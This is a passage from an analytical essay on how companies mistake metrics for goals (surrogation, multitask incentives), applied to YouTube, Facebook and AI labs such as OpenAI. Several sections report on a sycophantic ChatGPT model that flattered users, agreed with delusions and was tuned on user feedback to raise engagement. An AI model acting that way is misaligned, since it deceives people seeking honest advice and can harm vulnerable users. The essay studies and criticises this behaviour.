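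### How managers come to mistake the measure for the goal

A company that wants satisfied customers may send them a survey and track the average score. A manager who starts to treat the score as customer satisfaction itself is surrogating. The term comes from *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012), which reports two experiments on how pay affects this mistake. Participants paid on a single measure of a strategic goal surrogated more than those paid on several measures of the same goal.

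They explain the result by attribute substitution, the habit of answering an easier question instead of a hard one. For example, a manager asked whether customers are satisfied might answer with last month's score. This substitution is harder when the manager has three scores that disagree, because the disagreement is a reminder that none of them is customer satisfaction itself.

People might also favour the measure simply because it earns them money, which wouldn't be a mistake. Choi and colleagues could separate the two explanations because participants kept favouring the measure after the bonus ended, and even when doing so cost them money.

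In a follow-up study, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers who had helped choose the strategy surrogated less. To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it didn't reduce surrogation. A company that consults its staff about a new goal but doesn't let them choose it therefore shouldn't expect the consultation to reduce surrogation much.

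In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) tested whether a company's culture matters too. Eighty people recruited online read a short business case and made decisions as if they were managers. Half read about a company that valued stability and accountability, and half about one that valued invention. In each group, some received fixed pay and others were paid for performance. Those paid for performance surrogated significantly more than those on fixed pay, while culture made no detectable difference.

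With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, so culture may still matter somewhat. Reading a paragraph about an imaginary employer is also a weak substitute for years of working at a real one. Akinyele illustrates surrogation with a lecturer who raises students' grades to get better evaluations. That lecturer may know that the evaluations don't measure good teaching, in which case the example shows reactivity or gaming rather than surrogation.

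Other experiments suggest how surrogation develops. *Surrogation Fundamentals*, by Paul Black and colleagues, found that it can begin as soon as people see a measure, even when their pay doesn't depend on that measure. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* compared brain activity as people read phrases about measures and phrases about strategy. The difference resembled the one between concrete and abstract words, and greater mental effort was associated with less surrogation.

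The accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley found in 2019 that people whose pay depended on a measure first skewed their decisions to favour it, then came to believe that it influenced the real goal more than they had previously thought. They possibly did so because the belief made their decisions easier to live with. Both effects were weaker when people could explain their decisions in writing.

A north-star metric recreates the conditions that produced the most surrogation in these experiments, since everyone works towards a single number that someone else chose. The 2013 result suggests that YouTube's leaders, who chose the billion-hour goal, should have been less prone to surrogation than engineers who joined in 2015 and inherited it. But Cristos Goodrow, who had originally argued for watch time, announced in a celebratory blog post that a billion hours represented viewers' enjoyment.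 One blog post doesn't refute an experiment, but it suggests that choosing a metric gives people little protection against surrogation once they have defended it for five years.

Companies can also switch from one measure to several after the first has caused harm. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to sell each customer more products, opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. According to NC State's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*, the bank now uses a range of customer-focused measures instead of emphasising one.

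### Paying for the part that can be measured

A bonus can distort people's work even when everyone understands what the measure means. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Its example is the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but miss curiosity and creative thinking. Because teachers' time is limited, paying them for scores can draw time away from what the tests miss.

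In the model, the employer pays

Wage = *α* × measured output + *β*

where *β* is a fixed salary and *α* is the bonus for each unit of measured output. The employee doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, so a fixed salary still gets some work done. Beyond that point, further work is unpleasant and needs a reward. An hour is equally tiring whichever part of the job it goes to.

Suppose an engineer at the recipe app is content to work eight hours a day, split between the search box (*s* hours) and the feed of photographs (*f* hours). Work on search helps people find recipes, but nobody measures that. Work on the feed brings in visits, which the company counts. The day's work is worth *s* × (4 + *f*), so work on the feed is worthless if *s* is zero and nobody can find a recipe.

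| Pay | Hours on search | Hours on the feed | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 6 | 2 | 6 × (4 + 2) = 36 |
| Salary plus a bonus for visits | 0 | 10 | 0 × (4 + 10) = 0 |

On a fixed salary, the engineer has no reason to prefer either task and will follow the manager's request for the best split, six hours and two. With a bonus, only time on the feed earns extra pay, so the engineer spends every hour on it, works two hours longer and produces nothing of value. Any bonus above zero has this effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, when the unmeasured part is essential in this way, the best contract contains no bonus.

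The result depends on the word "essential". If an hour on either task were worth three units regardless of the other, the fixed salary would produce 24 units and the bonus 30. The company should then pay the bonus if the two extra hours cost it less than six units. It is also an exaggeration to assume that the engineer is indifferent between the tasks, since many engineers would be embarrassed by a broken search box. In a more general version, bonuses can be stronger if the two tasks help each other, and should be weaker the more the tasks compete for time.

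Holmstrom and Milgrom point to several contracts that fit their model. Commercial construction contracts often penalize late completion, but home renovation contracts rarely do. A commercial client can specify and check quality, while a homeowner who paid for speed might get a careless job. They mention another possible explanation, that homeowners keep changing their minds about the design. Similarly, a magazine may pay a freelancer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed salary. Gawker was unusual by this standard because it judged its staff writers rather like pieceworkers, with no comparable measure of the quality of their posts.

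One of the model's other remedies, besides abolishing the bonus, is to give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, so that nobody has to choose between them. Several companies did something like this. OpenAI had a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and YouTube had one for digital wellbeing. But when a team like this disagrees with the team whose work is measured, a manager above them has to make the choice that the split was meant to remove, and only one team has a figure to support its case.

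Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, incentives should be weak wherever quality is hard to measure, so a sensible company would never have tied bonuses to visits. The company may have done so partly because it, like the engineer, is judged on what others can measure. Its investors can see users, hours and revenue, but they can't see whether people found what they were looking for. Executives who own shares then have a strong reason to raise the numbers investors see, even if they understand the case for weak incentives.

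### What holds a metric in place

These studies and the earlier cases suggest five possible causes of entrenchment.

Outsiders may use the number to compare companies. Advertisers needed ratings to agree on a price, and no station could stop using them alone.

A proxy objective may persist because a company ties targets or pay to the metric. The best evidence comes from comparing Gawker with *The New York Times*, since both had the same traffic data but only Gawker's writers could lose their jobs over it.

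A company's tests may detect only fast signals, because teams that want to release something every week will use a measure that changes within a week. YouTube's staff made about 150 small changes in 2016 to reach a billion hours by the end of the year. If each had needed a six-month trial to see whether viewers were still glad they had spent the extra time watching, no change made after June could have counted toward the goal.

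Companies build teams and tools around a metric. Facebook had a growth team, and Meta's character team has reward models, annotators and a release process that all exist to raise engagement. Replacing the goal would mean rebuilding much of this.

Finally, people may redefine the goal to fit the metric. Music engineers came to define a satisfied user as one who stays. Facebook named its points for comments and reactions "meaningful social interactions", and that name made it hard to say in a meeting that more of them might be bad.

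The table is a rough judgement of how much evidence there is for each cause. "Strong" means documents or first-hand accounts show it directly, "some" means the evidence is indirect, and a dash means there is little or no public evidence for it.

| Metric | Outside comparison | Targets or pay | Fast tests | Staff and tools | Shifted meaning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast ratings | Strong | Some | – | Strong | Some | Still central to advertising in 2011 |
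| Gawker's traffic | Some | Strong | Some | Some | – | Visitors replaced page views in 2010 |
| Netflix's star predictions | Some | Strong | Strong | Some | – | Viewing and retention replaced them |
| Facebook's active users | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong | Some | Meta still publishes a version |
| Facebook's interaction points | – | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Facebook changed the weights repeatedly |
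| YouTube's watch time | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | YouTube added surveys |
| ChatGPT's weekly and daily users | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | Revenue became the main metric in 2026 |
| Engagement with Meta's characters | – | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | The goal throughout 15 versions |
| SWE-bench Verified scores | Strong | – | Strong | – | – | OpenAI stopped reporting them in 2026 |

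No single cause is necessary for a proxy objective to persist. Meta's team pursued breadth and depth for a year, even though outsiders couldn't use either to compare its characters with anyone else's. Pay isn't necessary either, because writers at LaPlace in Paris chased clicks harder than their editors asked.

Targets seem to matter less once they end. Netflix's prize ended in 2009, after a team won it, and the company had little reason to keep chasing small gains in accuracy. YouTube says it turned its recommendations towards satisfaction in 2016, the year it reached its target of a billion hours of daily viewing. Two cases can't establish a rule, but a company whose target has an end point must at least decide what to pursue next. Facebook announced no end point for its goal of more meaningful interactions.

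Netflix's star predictions and SWE-bench Verified are the clearest cases of a company dropping a measure, and there is little sign in either case that people had confused the score with the goal. Netflix's engineers knew they were answering a proxy question, and OpenAI's engineers audited the test when scores stopped rising. This fits the idea that a metric becomes hard to remove once people treat it as the goal. The reverse could also be true, because the longer a metric lasts, the more time people have to write emails and blog posts that confuse it with the goal.

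The metrics that companies publish have lasted particularly long. Facebook changed what its feed ranking rewarded, but Meta still tells investors how many people use its apps each day. YouTube still reports hours watched, and OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in the same month that it told staff to stop pursuing them. This supports the idea that outside comparison keeps a metric alive, but not that it keeps the metric as an objective, since a company may go on publishing a figure it no longer uses to make decisions.

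The cases may overstate how entrenched metrics are, because a company that noticed a bad metric and quietly dropped it early would leave little record of having done so.

### Do companies simply use whatever predicts profit?

A simpler explanation doesn't require entrenchment. Companies want profit, so they use whichever metric predicts it best and switch when they find a better one. On this explanation, a metric that lasts ten years does so because it keeps predicting profit.

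OpenAI provides the best evidence for this view. Greg Brockman objected that weekly users are only a step towards revenue, which is almost exactly what the theory predicts a company's president would say. Although ChatGPT's user count had outside comparison, targets and years of habit behind it, a memo was enough to lower its priority.

YouTube also changed its metric quickly. Goodrow made his case for watch time in September 2011, and six months later the company accepted a 20% fall in views. A company that treated views as its goal would have reversed the change. Facebook likewise accepted less viewing time in 2018, when its staff feared losing people who no longer posted.

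The metrics also match how the companies earned their money. Netflix, which sells subscriptions, judged changes to its service by whether members stayed. Gawker and YouTube sold advertising, and Gawker counted visitors while YouTube counted hours watched. Habit and office politics alone would not produce such a close match.

But some decisions are hard to explain by profit. Facebook took three years to stop giving extra weight to the angry reaction, although the change turned out not to reduce activity. A company that cares only about profit should welcome such an improvement, especially when it is being criticised in the press, as Facebook was. The delay makes more sense if the existing weights had become the default and the people who wanted to change them had to prove their case.

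Zuckerberg's reluctance in April 2020 to stop boosting widely reshared posts is similar. According to notes of the meeting, he judged the change by whether it would reduce meaningful interactions, not by revenue or the number of people who might leave. He may well have thought that fewer interactions would eventually mean less money, but by then the company had come to discuss the question in terms of the metric.

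YouTube officially ranked its billion-hour goal above revenue while revenue was falling short of forecasts. This may still have been profit-seeking. Defenders of the profit theory can argue that hours watched in 2014 led to advertising in 2018, and cite YouTube's later growth as proof. But they could explain any decision as profit-seeking, including a decision to put revenue first. The theory is testable only if its supporters specify in advance which metric a company should drop and when, and few do.

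It also assumes that companies can tell which number predicts profit. Even Netflix needs enormous tests to detect a small change in retention, and retention is only one part of profit. A smaller company, or one looking for effects that take two years to appear, can't run such tests. It has to rely on a past relationship between its proxy and profit, and it may not notice for years that the relationship has stopped holding. So even a company that cared only about profit could keep using a bad proxy.

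The two explanations fit different parts of the record. Profit explains fairly well when these companies changed their main metric, and why an advertising business and a subscription business chose different ones. It explains much less well why, in the years between those changes, the companies kept a formula after employees had found a fault in it.

When the companies replaced their old metrics, YouTube moved from views to hours watched, Facebook from minutes spent to comments, and OpenAI from users to revenue. Each new metric fixed a problem with the old one, but it was still something the company already recorded, could add up across all its users, and could see change within days or weeks. A measure of whether people were better off would have had none of these three properties.

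YouTube's surveys are a partial exception. A model now predicts viewers' star ratings, so YouTube can estimate satisfaction for every video within seconds, and fast signals have lost much of their advantage. But the predicted rating is a new proxy. The system now optimizes for it, and most viewers never give a real rating that could show the prediction was wrong.

If profit is the main reason proxy objectives persist, a better metric will help only while it is also more profitable. Using surveys, tracking several measures at once and giving employees a say in choosing the goal should all reduce surrogation, but none of these gives a company a reason to accept less use of its product when that use makes money. Meta's default limit on teenagers' daily use, for example, came from a settlement with the states rather than from a better metric.

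## What the cases predict for AI labs

If the causes that kept older metrics in place also operate at AI labs, the labs are likely to repeat certain mistakes. The table lists six predicted mistakes, with an observation that would count against each prediction and a judgement of the evidence up to December 2026.

| Prediction | Cause | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
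| Numbers that a lab discloses to investors become internal targets | Investors use them to compare companies | A lab publishes a figure for years without tying goals, pay or launches to it | Supported at OpenAI |
| Quick test results outweigh slower judgements of harm | Frequent releases need a fast measure | A lab holds back the winner of an A/B test because experts or a slow study found harm | Supported, mainly by one launch |
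| A lab replaces a metric with one that closely tracks it | The new number has to be quick and already on record | The old and new metrics often move differently | Partly contradicted |
| Advertising brings back targets for frequency and time | Longer use leaves room for more adverts | A lab earns much of its income from adverts for several years without such targets | Untested |
| Measures of users' welfare come late and serve only as limits | They take months and cost more than counting | A lab sets a dated goal for welfare and accepts fewer users to meet it | Mostly supported |
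| Companies describe use as benefit | People redefine the goal to fit the number | A lab regularly reports that use rose and benefit didn't | Weakly supported |

### Investors' numbers and quick tests

Greg Brockman gave the share sale as a reason for making revenue OpenAI's main metric. According to Yildirim, he told staff that as a public company OpenAI would face "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". Companies rarely put the reason for a new target in writing so plainly. But OpenAI also needed the money, because it expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027 and was struggling to close a funding round after cutting the round's target from $30 billion to $20 billion. A private company with the same bills might have put revenue first too. Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, will be a useful second case once it has reported a few quarters of results.

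Disclosing a metric also gives a company a reason to define it broadly. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users (eWeek, *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*, 2026). The billion "active users" it announced at the end of July covered all its products, including its programming tool Codex (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Most people who use Codex probably use ChatGPT as well, so the wider definition may have added few people, but it still makes the two announcements harder to compare.

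The evidence that quick tests override slower judgement comes mostly from HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Georgetown Law quotes OpenAI's later explanation that it launched HH because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". In his "code red" seven months after that failure, Sam Altman called for more one-click feedback from ordinary users and less reliance on professional reviewers, The Mainstream reported. Professional reviewers can look up a claim before approving an answer, but few users do so before clicking a thumbs-up.

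The main evidence against this prediction is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 even though it flattered people less. But OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o at the same time, which set off what Platformer called the largest user backlash in the company's history, and it restored access to its older models within about a week. OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good the following February, but by then only one user in a thousand chose it on a given day, so the company risked losing few daily users.

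The public record probably exaggerates how often quick test results outweigh other concerns. If a lab tests a version that people love, decides it is bad for them and never releases it, outsiders are unlikely to hear about it.

### When users and revenue move apart

OpenAI rejected time spent and clicks as metrics in 2025 but kept return rates. It also set a goal for daily users, then put revenue first in 2026. If each new metric closely tracked the one before it, these changes would have made little difference to what staff did.

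Revenue has not closely tracked the number of users. In February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 50 million consumer subscribers among its 900 million weekly users (roughly 5.6%). In December, OpenAI had 100 million subscribers among 1.2 billion users (8.3%). Users grew by a third while subscribers about doubled, although the two announcements may use different definitions of a subscriber. Revenue stalled in the autumn while the number of users kept rising.

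A revenue target can lead staff to do different work than a target for weekly users would. Business customers bring in more revenue per user and higher margins, and The Express Tribune reports that OpenAI made them a priority in late 2025. A team trying to raise weekly users would have had less reason to pursue them.

The cases still support a weaker prediction, that labs will replace one number they can count quickly with another. This is almost too safe to be interesting, since few companies would choose a main metric they couldn't count.

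### Whether adverts reward long conversations

OpenAI now sells adverts but hasn't announced a target for minutes or messages. The business is too new for that to mean much.

The prediction also assumes that a chatbot would charge for adverts as a social feed does, mostly for showing them. Advertisers often pay search engines per click, so a thirty-second search for a new boiler can earn more than an hour of idle browsing. If OpenAI also charges per click, it will gain more from people who are about to buy something than from people who chat for hours. How it charges advertisers may therefore matter more than how many adverts it sells.

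### Late measures and generous descriptions

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that until 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In March 2025 Altman and other executives began receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company later added searches for suicidal conversations, alerts for parents and tests for sycophancy. OpenAI also said, in its August 2025 post on what it was optimising for, that it had worked with more than 90 physicians on ways to evaluate long conversations.

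These limits apply to a product that has separate growth targets. The October 2025 memo set a target for daily users and a deadline for reaching it, and OpenAI has announced nothing similar for welfare. The timing fits the prediction less well, because OpenAI and MIT had begun studying emotional dependence in 2024, before the worst publicity. But OpenAI didn't make the results a condition of launching HH.

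OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) is evidence that the company confuses use with benefit. OpenAI reported that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up and have tried twice as many kinds of task. It described its findings as a picture of "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity", but the data don't include any measure of benefit. Someone may write more because they have found new uses for ChatGPT, or because they have to keep correcting it.

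The 50% also depends on whether the average counts people who quit. Suppose four people each send 20 messages in their first month. Six months later, two of them send 30 a month and the other two have left. Average use has risen by 50% among those who stayed but fallen by 25% across all four. OpenAI excluded people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, and if its average also leaves out those who quit later, some of the growth comes from people quitting.

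One cheerful sentence in a company post is weak evidence of what its engineers believe. In August 2025 OpenAI had written that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign of success, so someone there understood that more time spent doesn't always mean the product is succeeding.

### How labs differ from platforms

YouTube can show an existing video to one more person for almost nothing, but an AI lab has to pay for computing power every time its model answers. This discourages labs from prolonging conversations. If an answer costs 1 cent to produce and brings in half a cent from adverts, the lab loses half a cent on each extra question. If the cost falls to 0.2 cents, the lab makes 0.3 cents on each extra question and gains from longer conversations.

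Prices have been falling about that quickly. In early July 2026 OpenAI released Luna, a model that cost a fifth as much as Sol, the most capable model in the same family. By the end of the month it had cut Luna's price by 80%, to 4% of Sol's original price. OpenAI was competing with cheap Chinese models, so its costs may have fallen by less than its prices. Still, the cost of an answer is probably only a temporary restraint on casual chat. The restraint will last longer for agents, which carry out long tasks and use far more computing power.

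Subscriptions and business contracts also give labs less reason to maximize time spent. OpenAI points out that an agent can book a doctor's appointment while the customer is doing something else, in which case time in the app is not a useful measure. A firm that pays for 500 employees will want to know what they got done. But an individual who depends on ChatGPT for companionship will also renew a subscription, so these incentives protect business customers better than lonely individuals. A lab that charges by the token may also earn more when its model does unnecessary work.

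Customers can check the results of many tasks they give to AI, which pushes labs towards real improvements. The Decoder reported that in February 2026 Altman told staff Codex had grown by about 50% in a week, shortly after OpenAI released a coding model that did well on benchmarks and ran 25% faster. A new desktop app may have helped, and a week is a short time. But programmers can run the code and see whether it works, so growth in a coding tool is better evidence of quality than growth in a companion app.

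A check helps only if the company acts on it. OpenAI kept training GPT-4o on users' preferences even though this hardly improved its test scores. Companies also have no answer key for checking advice about a marriage.

Labs can train a model directly on a signal, which pushes in the opposite direction, towards stronger effects than social media had. A feed has to choose among existing posts, while a chatbot writes a new answer for each person. Schechner and colleagues report that ChatGPT can draw on summaries of earlier conversations and stored facts about the user, and can copy the user's tone. If training rewards attachment, the model can adapt what it writes to one person's loneliness.

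Training can also help a lab correct a mistake. OpenAI could train GPT-5 to challenge delusions and release it to everyone, whereas Facebook couldn't rewrite its users' angry posts. Direct training therefore increases the effect of whichever signal the lab chooses, good or bad.

Because of these differences, the predictions should fit free chatbots and companion characters best, and coding agents sold to businesses worst. If business-focused labs try as hard as companion apps do to raise user return rates, the way a lab earns its money matters less than is argued here.

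### The dispute over the social-media comparison

Gretchen Krueger bases her argument for the comparison on watching people confide in a chatbot before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, while doing policy research at OpenAI, she tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it sometimes answered with disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger also saw how much vulnerable people trusted it. If a company trains such a system to bring people back, the system will tend to attract the users whom a bad answer can hurt most.

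Some mental health professionals think OpenAI underestimates how many of its users are vulnerable. They cite studies that found 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 40 million to 120 million people. OpenAI estimated that 560,000 were showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures could be right, since most people who are prone to delusions never have a crisis. But the larger one is the better guide to how many people might be harmed by a model that agrees with everything.

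Social media's engagement metrics may also have reached AI labs through ordinary hiring. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI hired thousands of people, many of them from technology companies that try to keep people on their screens. These employees probably brought their methods with them, including A/B tests and daily-user goals.

Those who reject the comparison can point to OpenAI and MIT's finding that most heavy users showed almost no sign of emotional use. People who rely on ChatGPT for spreadsheets and homework may be more like the many people who use a search engine every day and aren't called addicted, though the researchers didn't draw that conclusion. In the 2020 debate over Replika, some of Krueger's colleagues objected instead that adults should be allowed to do what they want.

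That appeal to adults' freedom is weaker when a product flatters people without telling them. Someone who chooses a romantic chatbot knows roughly what they are getting, but the person with the bad business plan thinks they are getting honest advice.

The disagreement depends largely on why people come back. A lab could investigate this by asking a random sample of returning users whether they had finished what they came to do. If new versions that raised return rates also consistently raised the share who said yes, the comparison between assistants and social media would look much weaker. If return rates rose while that share stayed flat or fell, Krueger's side would have the stronger case. OpenAI said in 2025 that it cared about whether people had done what they came for, so it presumably has some way of finding out.

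### Lawsuits, an inquiry and a law

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June, and California followed in November, bringing the number of states to at least ten.

The main charge in the eight lawsuits is that OpenAI falsely presented its products as safe. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states treat the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated people to increase engagement and build dependency. California's attorney general accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI could therefore lose all these cases without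 any court deciding whether a return rate is a harmful objective.

The lawsuits may matter more for the documents they make public, as the cases against Meta did. If the OpenAI cases reach trial, they could show whether the 5% goal for daily users affected bonuses or launches, which would help test several of the predictions.

A payout alone might not change OpenAI's behavior much. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares the cases with New Mexico's case against Meta, in which the state won $942 million, or about a week of OpenAI's revenue at its November rate. Meta's later settlement with a larger group of states also changed the product by limiting teenagers' hours. But 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, so the states suing OpenAI have less combined leverage. Seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys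 general, which may make it harder to recruit the other states.

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls, two months after Florida sued and the same month Meta settled. The timing suggests that legal pressure may have helped, but OpenAI had been planning separate protections for teenagers since at least 2025.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. The order didn't forbid anything, but the agency can use what it learns in later cases.

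California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is software. An earlier draft would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The law therefore deals with some effects of long conversations but lets companies pursue any metric.

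### Staff objections and published guidelines

OpenAI staff have won at least one argument about engagement. After the debate over Replika, the two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. OpenAI had no consumer chatbot then, so the ban did little harm to its business. Altman announced the end of the ban in October 2025, when ChatGPT was under pressure from competitors.

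The Model Behavior team lost the argument over HH, and engineers kept training on user preferences despite some colleagues' warnings. Employees had more success in a dispute over the company's politics, which *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reconstructs from internal messages. That dispute wasn't about engagement, but it suggests that executives sometimes give way to organised staff.

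Objecting may since have become riskier. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press.

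Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. The three worked on the safety of advanced models, not on ChatGPT's growth, so their case doesn't show that OpenAI punishes people for questioning a metric. Still, an engineer who thinks another release like HH should be held back may now be slower to say so. Open disagreement was common until recently, though, since 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition about the pace of AI development that summer.

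A published guideline can support a cautious employee, but OpenAI's Model Spec, which ruled out sycophancy, didn't stop the launch of HH. A critic quoted by Fortune found it concerning that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The Model Spec was more useful after the launch, when outsiders could use it to judge OpenAI by its own standard. To influence a launch, a guideline needs a test of whether the model follows it and a manager willing to act on the result.

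Competition weakens all of these pressures. Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users to 650 million between July and October 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*, and OpenAI's "code red" followed within weeks. A lab that accepts fewer daily users for the sake of their welfare may just send them to a rival with a friendlier model. Meta made much the same complaint about teenagers when it settled. OpenAI answered the eight states by asking for policies that cover the entire industry and "not just one company". The history of engagement metrics gives some reason to think OpenAI is right, though the request is also convenient for a defendant.
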